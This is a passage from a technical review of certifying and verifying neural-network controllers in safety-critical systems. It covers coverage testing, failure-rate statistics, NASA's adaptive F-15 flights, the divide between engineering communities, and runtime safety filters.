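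DO-178C relies on traceability, which means that engineers link each software requirement to the system requirement behind it, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Unexercised code indicates that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

At level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "cool at full power if the temperature is above 55 °C or the thermometer has failed", three tests are enough: one where neither condition holds, and one for each condition alone.

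This works for conventional software because the decisions are in the code, but a network's decisions are in its weights. For example, a program can compute both units of the two-unit network that reproduces the hand-written rule with the same few lines in a loop. These lines multiply, add, and replace the result with zero if it is negative. At 35 °C, the first unit's result is 1 and the second's is −7, which becomes 0. This one test executes every line and takes both branches of the only decision inside the loop, so it achieves 100% coverage even by the level A measure.

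Adding three units can make the network heat at full power at 59.5 °C while leaving its output unchanged below 59.4 °C and above 59.6 °C. One full-power command at 59.5 °C is enough to overheat the vessel. The test at 35 °C still passes, and it still achieves 100% coverage because the new units are rows in a table of numbers, not lines of code.

Engineers could instead measure coverage by unit, requiring the tests to switch each one both on and off. Two tests, at 20 and 60 °C, do this for all five units, and both give the correct command, so the spike remains undetected. Testing every combination of on and off states would be stricter, but the number of combinations can double with each additional unit.

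Traceability fails in a similar way. An auditor can trace the line of code that multiplies and adds back to a requirement for that arithmetic, but no particular weight in the network corresponds to the requirement to cool at 60 °C.

### What a theorem and a test score depend on

A control theorist could find the spike by checking the condition κ(x) ≤ 29 − 1.1x over the whole range, and could prove that a corrected network satisfies it. The proof would be exact, but it would depend on the number 1.1, which comes from a plant model.

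Models of well-understood machines can be wrong in surprising ways. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) describes tests in which NASA flew an MD-11 airliner using only engine thrust. When the crew turned off the hydraulics, the aircraft's natural speed changed by about as much as the simulator had predicted, but in the opposite direction. The simulator also predicted unstable sideways control at high altitude, which did not occur. In slides on a later NASA programme, Bosworth reported that an F-15 was more stable in flight than its aerodynamic model. Engineers may welcome errors in that direction, but a theorem proved about the model still might not have held for the real aircraft.

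A test score depends on the data in the same way. Suppose a machine learning researcher tests the network that has the spike on a million readings from normal operation, when the vessel stays between 28 and 32 °C. The network makes no errors. On readings spread evenly from 0 to 60 °C, it is wrong on up to about one in 300. Neither figure is the probability that the vessel will overheat, which depends on how often the vessel reaches 59.5 °C.

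According to the National Academies, machine-learning models in general can't be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of their training data, but that coverage is hard even to define for images and other inputs with many dimensions. Statistical theory bounds the error on new data, but the National Academies note that real deployments violate the assumptions behind those bounds.

### Three billion hours without a failure

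Engineers could avoid both dependencies by running the real system and counting its failures. The difficulty is the length of the trial. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a trial that a system with rate λ would survive at most 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3.0/λ.

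To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the trial must run for 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because a network with new weights is a new design.

Less demanding levels take less time to demonstrate, but even the upper limit of the SIL 1 band takes 34 years without a failure, compared with 34,000 years for SIL 4. The vessel's network needs 30 years without a failure because its target is one failure in ten years. Thirty vessels could complete that in one year, with about 11,000 daily runs in total. A simulator could complete the same number of runs much faster, but its results would again depend on the plant model.

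### Errors per decision and failures per hour

A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so an error rate per decision is very different from a failure rate per hour. If every wrong decision caused an accident, and errors were independent, a limit of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour would allow an error rate of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision.

But most wrong decisions don't cause accidents, because the plant can recover from them. Suppose the vessel's controller acts ten times a second and wrongly commands full heating 5% of the time, while the disturbance stays at its worst. That is 1,800 wrong commands an hour. One wrong command takes the vessel from 30 to only 35 °C, and the next correct command starts to bring the temperature back down. The vessel passes 60 °C only after five wrong commands in a row.

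If the errors are independent, a run of five begins about once every four days. Some mixtures of right and wrong commands would also overheat the vessel, so it would overheat more often than that. The error rate per decision would still be 5% if the same 1,800 errors occurred together in one three-minute stretch each hour, but the vessel would then pass 60 °C every hour, half a second after the stretch began.

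Errors in a control loop tend to occur together because successive inputs are similar and each command affects the next input. A network that wrongly heats at 50 °C will receive a slightly higher reading a moment later and may well make the same mistake again.

The National Academies say that a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, but far above the failure rates "below 10⁻⁹" that the techniques of IEC 61508-3 make possible for critical subsystems. They consider the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone.

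The comparison has several faults. The 10⁻⁹ has no unit, whereas the 5% is an error rate per photograph. Part 3 of the standard prescribes software techniques, not failure rates. The lower edge of the SIL 4 band is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a rate below it is stricter than any level requires. The National Academies also express the target as 99.99999999%, which corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰. Finally, mislabelling a photograph may be harmless, such as when a network confuses two breeds of dog.

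Correcting the units could make the gap larger or smaller. If every wrong image caused an accident, a camera taking ten images a second would need the error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image calculated above. If harm required many related errors, a much higher rate could be acceptable. The National Academies' practical conclusion, that designers must allow for substantial uncertainty in perception, holds in either case. Their claim that learning alone can't bridge the gap is better supported by the three billion hours needed to demonstrate such a rate directly, which are out of reach for any software, learned or not.

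### Harm without a fault

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. But a driver-assistance system can also cause a crash when its camera, computer and code all work as designed, because it may still not recognise what is on the road.

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, addresses this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers foreseeable misuse and situations that exceed what a system can do. A performance insufficiency is a limit on a system's technical capability, such as a camera's inability to pick out a white truck against a bright sky. It becomes dangerous when a triggering condition, here such a truck, exposes it.

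Engineers who follow ISO 21448 classify the situations a vehicle may meet as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. They try to make the known hazardous ones safe by improving or restricting the system. They search for unknown hazardous ones through analysis, simulation and driving, and argue that few enough remain undiscovered.

Ladkin recounts fatal crashes that fit this description. In two, a Tesla on Autopilot did not recognise an obstacle (a crossing truck in one case, a metal guardrail in the other) and the driver did not react. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system fitted by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, and used its own system instead, which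 did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

The Uber crash also shows a problem with counting errors per image. A benchmark would score each classification separately, but the danger came from a series of related errors.

Suppose the network controlling the vessel was trained on data with no temperatures above 55 °C, and it heats the vessel when it is at 58 °C. Nothing has broken, and the program computes the output its weights determine. This could still count as a systematic failure by IEC's definition, since the cause is deterministic and only a design change can remove it. The two standards therefore overlap, but in practice engineers look for different things. An engineer searching for faults compares the network with its specification, which may not mention 58 °C, while one following ISO 21448 asks which temperatures the network can't handle and how often the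 vessel will reach them.

### NASA's adaptive F-15

Few learned controllers have flown with people on board. Ladkin counts NASA's experiments from the 1990s onwards among the earliest and most successful uses of neural networks in adaptive control. His first example is an MD-11 controlled by engine thrust alone. In his account, a deep neural network translated the pilots' ordinary control inputs into engine commands and kept learning during flight.

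NASA's report does not support this. Burcham and colleagues describe a conventional controller with fixed calculations, made up of gains, integrators, limits, and feedback of quantities such as pitch rate and bank angle. The pilots entered a flight path and a track with the autopilot's knobs. A separate NASA report, *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System*, also describes pilot commands combined with feedback from the aircraft. Two boxes in Burcham and colleagues' block diagrams are labeled "feedback network", an ordinary control engineering term for a feedback circuit or calculation. That label may have caused the confusion. The MD-11 did land successfully on thrust alone, but it used a conventional controller, so the landing is not evidence about neural networks.

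*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports on flights in early 2006 with a heavily modified F-15 research aircraft. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft would respond like an ideal model. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections when the real response differed from the ideal one.

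Each of the three networks multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results, so they were far from deep. Together they had 23 weights. Every 0.0125 seconds, a learning rule adjusted the weights in proportion to the remaining error. The engineers limited the size of the weights and set dead zones, which made the networks ignore small errors so that they would not adapt constantly.

#### The proof and the safety limiter

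*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, reports that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. This means they can't grow without limit, but the error could still be large or the aircraft unpleasant to fly. In the control scheme, the pilot is a source of commands, not part of the loop.

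The team relied on a safety monitor rather than the theorem to protect the aircraft. The networks ran on a single processor with no backup, and the main concern was a hardover, in which a faulty network suddenly commands a large movement and holds it. The first monitor returned control to the conventional system when the aircraft exceeded set limits. In simulation, a hardover in pitch triggered this monitor at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A hardover in roll did not trigger the monitor.

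Larson and colleagues therefore added a limiter that followed the network's command within a moving window. The command could change quickly inside the window but could not keep moving in one direction faster than the window itself moved. If the command stayed at the window's edge for too long, the conventional controller took over. In the pitch example, the limiter reduced the peak to about 2.3 g.

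The engineers then inserted hardovers at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. They looked for loads above 80% of the airframe's design limit. They also ran the same test cases on the original model, the generated code and the flight hardware, and wrote a test for each software requirement.

These tests covered chosen cases. For adaptive flight control more generally, Ladkin quotes Nguyen and Jacklin (2010), who wrote that the approach at the time was to verify the network "over an exhaustive state space using the Monte Carlo simulation method". But Monte Carlo simulation takes random samples, so it does not cover the state space exhaustively. If 10,000 random runs produce no failures, the formula above gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such runs would fail.

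#### What happened in flight

To test the networks, the team froze one half of the horizontal tail in software, at 0, −2 or −4 degrees from its normal position. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. A rating below 4 belongs to the best of the scale's levels. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from the networks. The second pilot's ratings for precise tracking were the least favourable:

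| Position of the frozen tail surface | Networks off | Networks on, pitch | Networks on, roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| −2 degrees | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| −4 degrees | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the two cases rated 7, the pilot experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which his corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other. The engineers traced this to a weight in the pitch network that responded to roll. A larger weight in the roll network would have countered it, but the network did not learn one because the errors during the oscillation stayed within the dead zone.

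The oscillation was consistent with the theorem, since an oscillation can be bounded. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they observed in simulated manoeuvres, but those manoeuvres did not represent this task.

The pilots adapted as well. On his first attempt with the frozen tail and no networks, the other pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5 for the two parts of the task. On a later day he rated the same failure 3 and 3, which left the networks little to improve. Still, in one of his flights with the networks on, the aircraft felt more responsive, and the unwanted roll when he pulled the stick fell by about 30%.

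A follow-up by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, summarised the earlier flights. The networks had shown potential when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but when a control surface failed, they gave little or no improvement and were prone to pilot-induced oscillations.

#### Why certification did not follow

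According to a NASA fact sheet written before the flights, the team expected the flights to prove both the performance of the technology and the process for testing it. NASA cleared the aircraft for flight tests within a limited range of speeds and altitudes. That clearance is much narrower than civil certification, and the project's reports do not mention any attempt by the team to get civil certification.

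Several features would have made certification difficult. The single processor would not have met the redundancy requirements for a critical function on an airliner. The team also left some minor software discrepancies uncorrected and worked around them with procedures, which is reasonable for a research flight with test pilots. Learning in flight is a deeper problem because the weights change between take-off and landing. Engineers can test the learning rule on the ground, but not every set of weights it might produce.

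NASA could accept these weaknesses because it assumed that the network might do anything and based its safety argument on the limiter and the conventional controller, which engineers could analyse. That argument justified flying the network under supervision, but it gave no reason to trust the network itself. The flight results gave manufacturers little incentive to pay for evidence that the network could be trusted.

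## What keeps the communities apart, and whether it slows the work

NASA's F-15 project combined a stability proof, three neural networks and a safety monitor in one aircraft. According to the National Academies, the field rarely works this way. Their report's most important finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities differ in methods, standards and culture, and that machine learning will not reach its potential in safety-critical systems until the two reconcile these differences.

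The committee that wrote the report also judged that the two communities have minimal contact. This is expert opinion, since the committee did not count joint papers or shared committees. The finding concerns two communities, not three. The committee describes engineers of safety-critical systems as already combining control design, model checking and software testing during design and testing, with machine learning as the new addition.

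Vernade and colleagues instead describe a divide between control theory and reinforcement learning. They equate safety in control with satisfying constraints, so they do not consider the hazards and tolerable risks of functional safety. Fink and colleagues' claim of a split among three communities therefore rests largely on evidence about pairs of communities.

### What each community rewards

Vernade and colleagues trace the difference between control and reinforcement learning to where each field tests its ideas. Reinforcement learning researchers worked mostly in simulators and came to value fast convergence, efficient use of samples and good exploration. Control engineers worked with physical machines, where a crash is expensive, so they put stability first. They came to regard optimal performance as a luxury, partly because some designs that were optimal on paper proved too fragile to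 use.

Each field therefore rewards different things. A control paper typically needs a formal certificate, such as a Lyapunov proof. Control theorists have widely accepted certificates produced by computation only fairly recently. A reinforcement learning paper needs a good score on a standard benchmark. Many reinforcement learning researchers also accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with enormous computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers who accept this have little reason to spend a year studying the physics of one vessel.

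A functional safety engineer succeeds when an assessor accepts the safety case for one product in one stated environment. The National Academies observe that machine learning researchers prefer solutions that work across many environments, and that they often define those environments only implicitly, through the data. A network trained on records from a hundred vessels might control the average vessel better than one trained on a single vessel, but the engineer would find it harder to tell an assessor exactly where that network can be trusted.

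Useful work can earn little credit under these reward systems. Suppose an engineer measures the vessel's growth factor, finds that it lies between 1.08 and 1.12, and proves that a particular network keeps the temperature between 5 and 55 °C if it starts in that range. An assessor would want this result, but a machine learning reviewer could object that it concerns one tiny plant, and a control theorist could object that it is a calculation and not a theorem about a class of plants.

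According to *Science of Safe AI*, the AI industry gives safety less priority because its value is hard to turn into money, so governments should fund academics to study it. Many participants in the workshop behind the paper were academics with government grants for this research, so they had an interest in that conclusion.

### Training and access to information

The National Academies call for graduate courses that combine machine learning, information technology, systems safety and security, and cooperation between people and machines. Their list does not name control theory. The recommendation implies that such courses are scarce, but the committee does not report how many engineers have studied more than one of these subjects, or whether those who have build safer systems.

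Hong (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argues that developers of machine learning products seldom use established hazard analysis methods such as STPA because they are labour-intensive and depend heavily on experienced safety engineers. Hong proposes letting a large language model carry out parts of a modified STPA, with people checking the critical steps. This is a position paper, and the savings it describes are expectations.

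Access to documents is also uneven. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers, and often their code, free online. ISO and IEC sell their standards, and a company's safety case may contain trade secrets. A doctoral student can therefore quickly reproduce a benchmark result but may never see a complete safety case for an industrial controller. Some companies publish summaries. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, note that Waymo, General Motors and Baidu all issued safety reports on their automated vehicles in 2018.

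Data is also scarce. The National Academies credit public datasets such as ImageNet with driving progress in machine learning, and report that very few safety-critical applications have such datasets. The price of a standard is probably a small obstacle for a company developing a product, but it matters more to a university group deciding whether to take up the subject.

### The gap in the literature

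Publication counts suggest that the communities rarely meet. Schöning and Pfisterer (2023), in *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, counted papers in Scopus, a large bibliographic database. For 2021, they found more than 6,000 publications with the keyword "Neural Network" and more than 6,000 with "Closed-Loop Control Systems", but only 83 with both. Over time, the number of publications with each keyword grew exponentially, while the number with both grew only linearly.

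These counts partly measure vocabulary. A paper on a reinforcement learning policy for a robot arm describes a neural network in a closed loop, but may never use the phrase "closed-loop control system". The figure of 83 also lacks a baseline. If Scopus had added three million papers that year and exactly 6,000 had carried each keyword, about 12 would have carried both by chance, far fewer than 83. But the real totals may have been much higher than 6,000, which would raise the number expected by chance. The counts are consistent with a gap, but they can't show how wide it is.

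Zhang and Li read the papers instead of only counting them. They searched six digital libraries for work from 2011 to 2018 on testing and verifying neural networks in safety-critical control software. The search produced 950 papers after they removed duplicates, and successive rounds of screening left 27. They then followed the references in those papers and found another 56, which brought the total to 83. (That it matches the Scopus figure is a coincidence.)

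The original search had therefore missed two thirds of the relevant work. It found only papers that mentioned all four of the following: a physical system such as a self-driving car, a verification or assurance activity, safety, and deep learning or autonomous agents. Papers written for only one community would often leave one of these out. However, Zhang and Li also selected papers broadly. They classed 59 of the 83 papers as being about safety-critical systems in general, and many of these studied image classifiers, not controllers.

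They then compared the papers with the properties that IEC 61508 requires of software at four stages: architecture design, module testing, integration with the hardware, and final verification. They found no strong connections between the methods and the standards. At the architecture stage, the papers were distributed as follows.

| Property | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Engineers can predict the behaviour, even after an error | 31 |
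| Freedom from intrinsic design faults | The design itself does not cause failures | 10 |
| Fault tolerance | The software stays safe despite internal or external errors | 5 |
| Verifiable and testable design | Engineers can check the design in practice | 2 |
| Correctness | The design responds properly to the safety requirements | 1 |
| Completeness | The design covers every safety requirement | 0 |
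| Defence against common cause failure | One event cannot disable several redundant parts at once | 0 |

Understandability has the most papers in the table, 31, but about 25 of them explain single decisions or visualise the layers of a network. Zhang and Li consider such work "not meaningful for safety assurance". Explaining why the vessel's network cooled at 58 °C does not show what it will do at 59.5 °C.

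The zero for common cause failure points to a real gap. Designers often run several networks to improve accuracy, but if all of them read the same stuck thermometer, they will all be wrong. Safety engineers have worried about common cause failures like this for decades.

Zhang and Li's comparison has 19 combinations of stage and property across all four stages, and 8 have no papers. Three of the 8 concern precisely defined test configurations, which Zhang and Li say were outside the scope of the papers they selected, so those gaps may reflect the selection. On the other hand, 47 of the 83 papers had an author from industry or used a real industrial system. This does not mean that functional safety engineers took part, since an author from any technology company would count. The review ends in November 2018, and most of the closed-loop verification tools in current use came later.

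In 2023, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues still called the literature "vast and fragmented" in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. They found it divided by application, type of AI, stage of development and applicable standard, and reported that no structured method for developing safety-critical systems that use AI was generally accepted.

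Safety engineering is divided too. The car industry grades integrity from A, the least demanding level, to D, whereas level A is the most demanding in aviation. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues also report that the aviation standards do not take IEC 61508 as their reference. An engineer who moves from cars to aircraft therefore has to learn a different grading scheme and different standards, even when no neural network is involved.

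### Does the separation slow safe learned controllers?

Fink and colleagues' second claim was that the separation makes safe learned controllers harder to build. If it also delays them, four things have to be true:

1. The communities work differently.
2. A learned controller that is fit for use needs the work of all three.
3. Translating between them costs time or introduces errors.
4. Nothing else accounts for the delay.

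There is little doubt that the communities work differently. The National Academies, Vernade and colleagues, and Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues reached that conclusion separately and from different directions. But the differences may be shrinking. Vernade and colleagues see control researchers adopting data-driven methods and reinforcement learning researchers working on physical systems, and expect the histories of the two fields to merge.

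#### Whether every controller needs all three

The vessel's network can remain an ordinary controller because an independent trip enforces the 60 °C limit. A plant owner would need functional safety engineers for the trip and someone to train the network. A proof about the loop would be useful because it could show that the trip will rarely have to act, but a year of records from 30 vessels could support the same claim. NASA used similar reasoning for its F-15, which flew with a limiter instead of a proof about the network.

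The National Academies write that companies have deployed some learned systems without ensuring the properties that would protect people. Zhang and Li found that the leading method for testing automated cars was to compare the complete vehicle's inputs with its outputs. So a controller can reach the market without a contribution from every discipline, though perhaps it shouldn't.

The argument that separation slows the work applies mainly to ambitious designs, where the network itself has to prevent the harm and a regulator has to agree that it does. For example, an aircraft whose learned controller has no conventional backup would need evidence about the flight dynamics, the network's outputs and the remaining risk, and no single discipline can supply all of it. The argument applies much less to a network that works behind an independent safeguard.

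#### What translation costs

Translation errors between the communities are easy to find. At CERN, published code left out the word NOT from a fan-speed requirement. Ladkin described a conventional flight controller as a deep neural network, perhaps because of a box labelled "feedback network". The National Academies compared an error rate per photograph with a failure rate that had no unit.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues make a similar comparison, between 99% accuracy and 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. They also quote an earlier paper that converts this hourly rate into one failure every "114.155 years". The point is evidently a thousands separator, as in Spanish, because the correct figure is about 114,000 years. A reader who took it for a decimal point would mistake the failure rate of the strictest integrity level for one on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

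The entry on AI in IEC 61508 covers only its use for fault correction. In another misreading, Zhang and Li write that the standard does not apply to verifying neural-network software because it does not recommend AI technologies. An engineer who relied on this reading might give up on using a network for the vessel.

Researchers also lose time by solving the same problem twice. Vernade and colleagues mention optimism in the face of uncertainty, a rule that makes an algorithm favour actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The control and statistics communities discovered it independently. Several fields likewise invented runtime monitors separately.

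The time any of this takes is much harder to estimate. Fink and colleagues report that a requirement often goes back and forth several times before everyone agrees on it, but they don't say how long this takes. Hong calls hazard analysis time-consuming, but most of that time goes into analysis that even an engineer fluent in all three disciplines would have to do, such as working out how the vessel might explode.

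Studies of practitioners address related questions, but they do not measure how much time control engineers, safety engineers and computer scientists lose to misunderstanding. *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) asked experienced members of both professions which technical tasks they should work on together and which recommendations from the literature they found relevant. It records opinions about collaboration, and these two professions are not the ones that have to agree on a safety case. The bibliography of *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) includes work on closer subjects, such as a 2023 interview study on assuring automated driving systems that adapt through machine learning and surveys on requirements for machine learning.

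The evidence thus supports the claim that translation introduces errors. That it costs some time is very likely, and the amount is unknown.

#### Other explanations for slow progress

The last premise is the weakest, because several other things could have held learned controllers back.

The technical problem would be hard even if the communities shared a vocabulary. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. According to the National Academies, current tools can fail to verify even small networks if training did not make them smooth enough, and verification is orders of magnitude short of the scale of the perception networks in use at the end of 2024. VNN-COMP has since included much larger networks, but mostly as challenges.

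An experiment by Vernade and colleagues shows how the difficulty persists even when the people involved know both fields. Their trained running robot failed when they halved the damping in its joints. They then retrained the network to choose target angles instead of torques, and added an adaptive controller from control theory to make the joints follow those angles. With the damping halved, this robot kept running, while a version with a fixed joint controller did only slightly better than the original.

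The two fields shared a notation by then, but adaptive controllers of this type come with a stability proof for linear systems, and a robot whose feet hit the ground is far from linear. The difference between the robot and its linear reference model grew so large that it no longer gave the controller useful information. Vernade and colleagues reset the model to the robot's actual state at every step, used a very small learning rate and limited one of the gains. The controller worked, but they acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees no longer applied.

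Another possibility is that conventional controllers are good enough. The most common industrial controller acts on the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. Schöning and Pfisterer point out that it is popular because engineers understand how to adjust its three settings. For a process such as the vessel, a network may not improve control enough to justify producing the evidence it requires. The F-15's pilots found no consistent improvement from its networks.

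Schöning and Pfisterer offer three reasons why neural networks have made little progress in control: the complexity of the systems, unpredictable disturbances, and a tradition of relying on physical models. Only the last reason concerns a divide between communities. Unpredictable disturbances are a weak explanation because conventional controllers face them too.

Slow adoption can also be the right decision. An aviation authority would have been wise to wait for results such as Bak and Tran's on the ACAS Xu prototype. The National Academies suggest that machine learning researchers are willing to enter safety-critical fields before they have examined all the risks. If so, slowing some products down could be one of the main benefits of more contact with safety engineers.

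Specialisation has advantages as well. VNN-COMP leaves out the plant and the hazard, but its narrow, well-defined problem lets researchers compare tools fairly and improve them quickly. ARCH-COMP's tools then use some of the same techniques to analyse the closed loop. If everyone who built a network verifier had also needed to understand chemical plants and injury statistics, there would probably be fewer good verifiers. Vernade and colleagues similarly regard the different priorities of control and reinforcement learning as a logical result of the settings in which the two fields developed.

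The F-15 project combined the disciplines, but it did not lead to certification, and obstacles such as the changing weights were technical. Control, safety and formal methods specialists also work together at CERN, but the cooling-tower network there had not gone into service when Fink and Fernández Adiego described it. Two projects prove little, but a shared vocabulary would not have removed the main obstacle in either case.

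A delay caused by misunderstanding could be small compared with other delays. Suppose confusion between the three professions adds six weeks to the vessel project, and the failure-free trial on 30 vessels takes another 52 weeks. If these were the only two delays, perfect communication would shorten the project by about a tenth. The confusion would matter more if it led to a wrong requirement that nobody discovered until after the trial, because the trial would then have to start again.

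A study could settle some of this by following a set of similar projects and recording how many hours went into each requirement and whether each correction came from a misunderstanding, a technical failure or new information. It could then compare teams that had all three professions from the start with teams that brought them in one after another. None of the reviews and reports above did anything like this, and perhaps nobody has. The claim that separation slows the development of safe learned controllers is plausible, but the size of the effect is unmeasured and the claim's last premise is open to serious doubt.

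### What efforts to join the communities have produced

The National Academies want an effort on AI in physical systems that is modelled on the US cyber-physical systems initiative and equally bold. That initiative began around the turn of the century to integrate computing with physical machinery. Agencies including the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Department of Transportation ran the programmes that followed. The National Academies credit these programmes with a profound impact on health care, transport, agriculture and manufacturing, but give no figures or comparison.

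One result of the initiative appeared in 2023 and 2024, when the NSF selected researchers for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which it ran with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to *Science of Safe AI*, most of these researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. By then, people could build careers in cyber-physical systems, and researchers in that field were among the first to take up the problem of learned components. It is hard to know how many would have done so without the initiative.

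The organisers of the programme's 2025 workshop invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to add other perspectives. They concluded that AI safety needs four communities (human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models and formal methods), but did not include functional safety.

The list of participants shows the same pattern. Of roughly 80 people, two had company affiliations, six came from the NSF and one was partly at NASA. Nearly all the others were at universities, and nobody represented a certification body or a manufacturer of safety systems. A professor may also sit on a standards committee, though, and the participants did list several relevant standards, including the ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI. The workshop produced a research agenda, but it is not yet clear how useful it will be to someone preparing a safety case.

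DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aimed more directly at verification. The National Academies say it played a pivotal role in advancing the verification of systems with learned components. However, they do not name a tool, deployed system or certificate that came out of it, so their statement is little more than an expert endorsement.

Two other efforts each connect a different pair of communities. Learning for Dynamics and Control, an annual conference that began in 2019, gives control theorists and machine learning researchers a shared place to publish. The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme connected machine learning with safety engineering and produced a step-by-step method for building the safety case for a learned component. Engineers can use this method directly, unlike the output of most of these efforts.

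Changing what researchers are rewarded for might do more to bring the communities together than another workshop. The National Academies propose benchmark datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm would be in each. A learning algorithm would have to keep the risk (probability times severity) below a limit across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs.

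A simple version for the vessel could have two scenarios. In a normal run, the worst outcome is a spoiled batch, which has a severity of 1. In the other scenario, the thermometer jams and the vessel may rupture, which has a severity of 100. Suppose jams affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 runs.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils the batch in a normal run | 0.1% | 1% |
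| Ruptures the vessel when the thermometer jams | Always | 10% of the time |
| Risk per run if jams are rare | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Risk per run if jams are common | 0.101 | 0.020 |

On an ordinary benchmark of normal runs, A would have a tenth of B's errors. On a benchmark that includes severity, the two are equal if jams are rare, and B is five times better if they are common. A safety engineer would have to supply the severities and the range of frequencies for this second benchmark, and a control engineer would have to supply a model of the vessel with its faults. Machine learning researchers could then compete on it as they already do on others. The severities would still be a matter of judgement, and a controller could exploit any scenario the designers forgot.

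## Methods that combine the disciplines: runtime assurance and learned certificates

NASA protected its F-15 with a limiter that checked the neural networks' commands and a conventional controller that could take over. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A neural network controls the plant, a monitor checks the network's commands or their effect on the plant, and a simpler controller takes over if the check fails. Machine learning researchers train the network, control theorists or formal methods experts supply the condition that the monitor checks, and safety engineers assess the remaining risk.

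Learned certificates combine the disciplines before the controller runs. A neural network supplies a candidate Lyapunov or barrier function for the control loop, and a verifier searches for counterexamples.

### A filter for the vessel

Suppose the vessel's network always commands −3.5. If the vessel starts at 58 °C and the disturbance stays at +1, it passes 60 °C on the sixth step. A filter between the network and the cooling valve can prevent this with one rule:

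apply the network's command u if 1.1x + u + 1 ≤ 30; otherwise apply −4.

The sum 1.1x + u + 1 is the largest deviation the vessel could have one step later. The filter lets the first five commands through. By the sixth, the vessel is at 59.83 °C and the network's command could take it to 60.31 °C, so the filter applies full cooling and the temperature falls to 59.81 °C.

The proof that this always works has two cases. If a command passes the test, the next deviation is at most 30 by the definition of the test. If it fails, full cooling keeps the next deviation to at most 1.1·30 − 4 + 1 = 30. Neither case depends on the network, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size, even one that keeps learning while it runs.

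The guarantee covers only the 60 °C limit. A network that always commanded −4 would pass every test, but without disturbance it would cool a vessel from 30 °C to below 0 °C in six steps.

### How each community builds it

Researchers in real-time computing developed the Simplex architecture, in which decision logic switches between a complex controller and a verified one. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried a similar design on a simulated wheeled robot. A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units steered the robot through a left turn. The network had learned from 100 demonstrations without obstacles, but the researchers put obstacles in the robot's way. Every 0.2 seconds, a reachability tool computed where the network could take the robot over the next few steps. If that region touched an obstacle, a hand-written controller took over and steered around it.

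Aviation has a standard practice for such designs, ASTM F3269. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes it as a framework for assuring a complex function while it runs instead of during design.

Control theorists call their version of runtime assurance a safety filter. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) demonstrate three kinds on a vehicle that is 8 metres from an obstacle and moving at 6 metres per second, with a controller that never brakes. The vehicle needs 3.6 metres to stop at full braking. A switching filter lets the controller drive until exactly that distance remains, then applies full braking.

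A filter based on a barrier function limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. At every moment it solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the controller's own. In the example, it starts braking gently with 6.6 metres left. A predictive filter instead checks whether some plan would still stop the vehicle within the next 1.5 seconds. It doesn't require a full description of the safe set in advance, but above 7.5 metres per second it finds no such plan, however far away the obstacle is.

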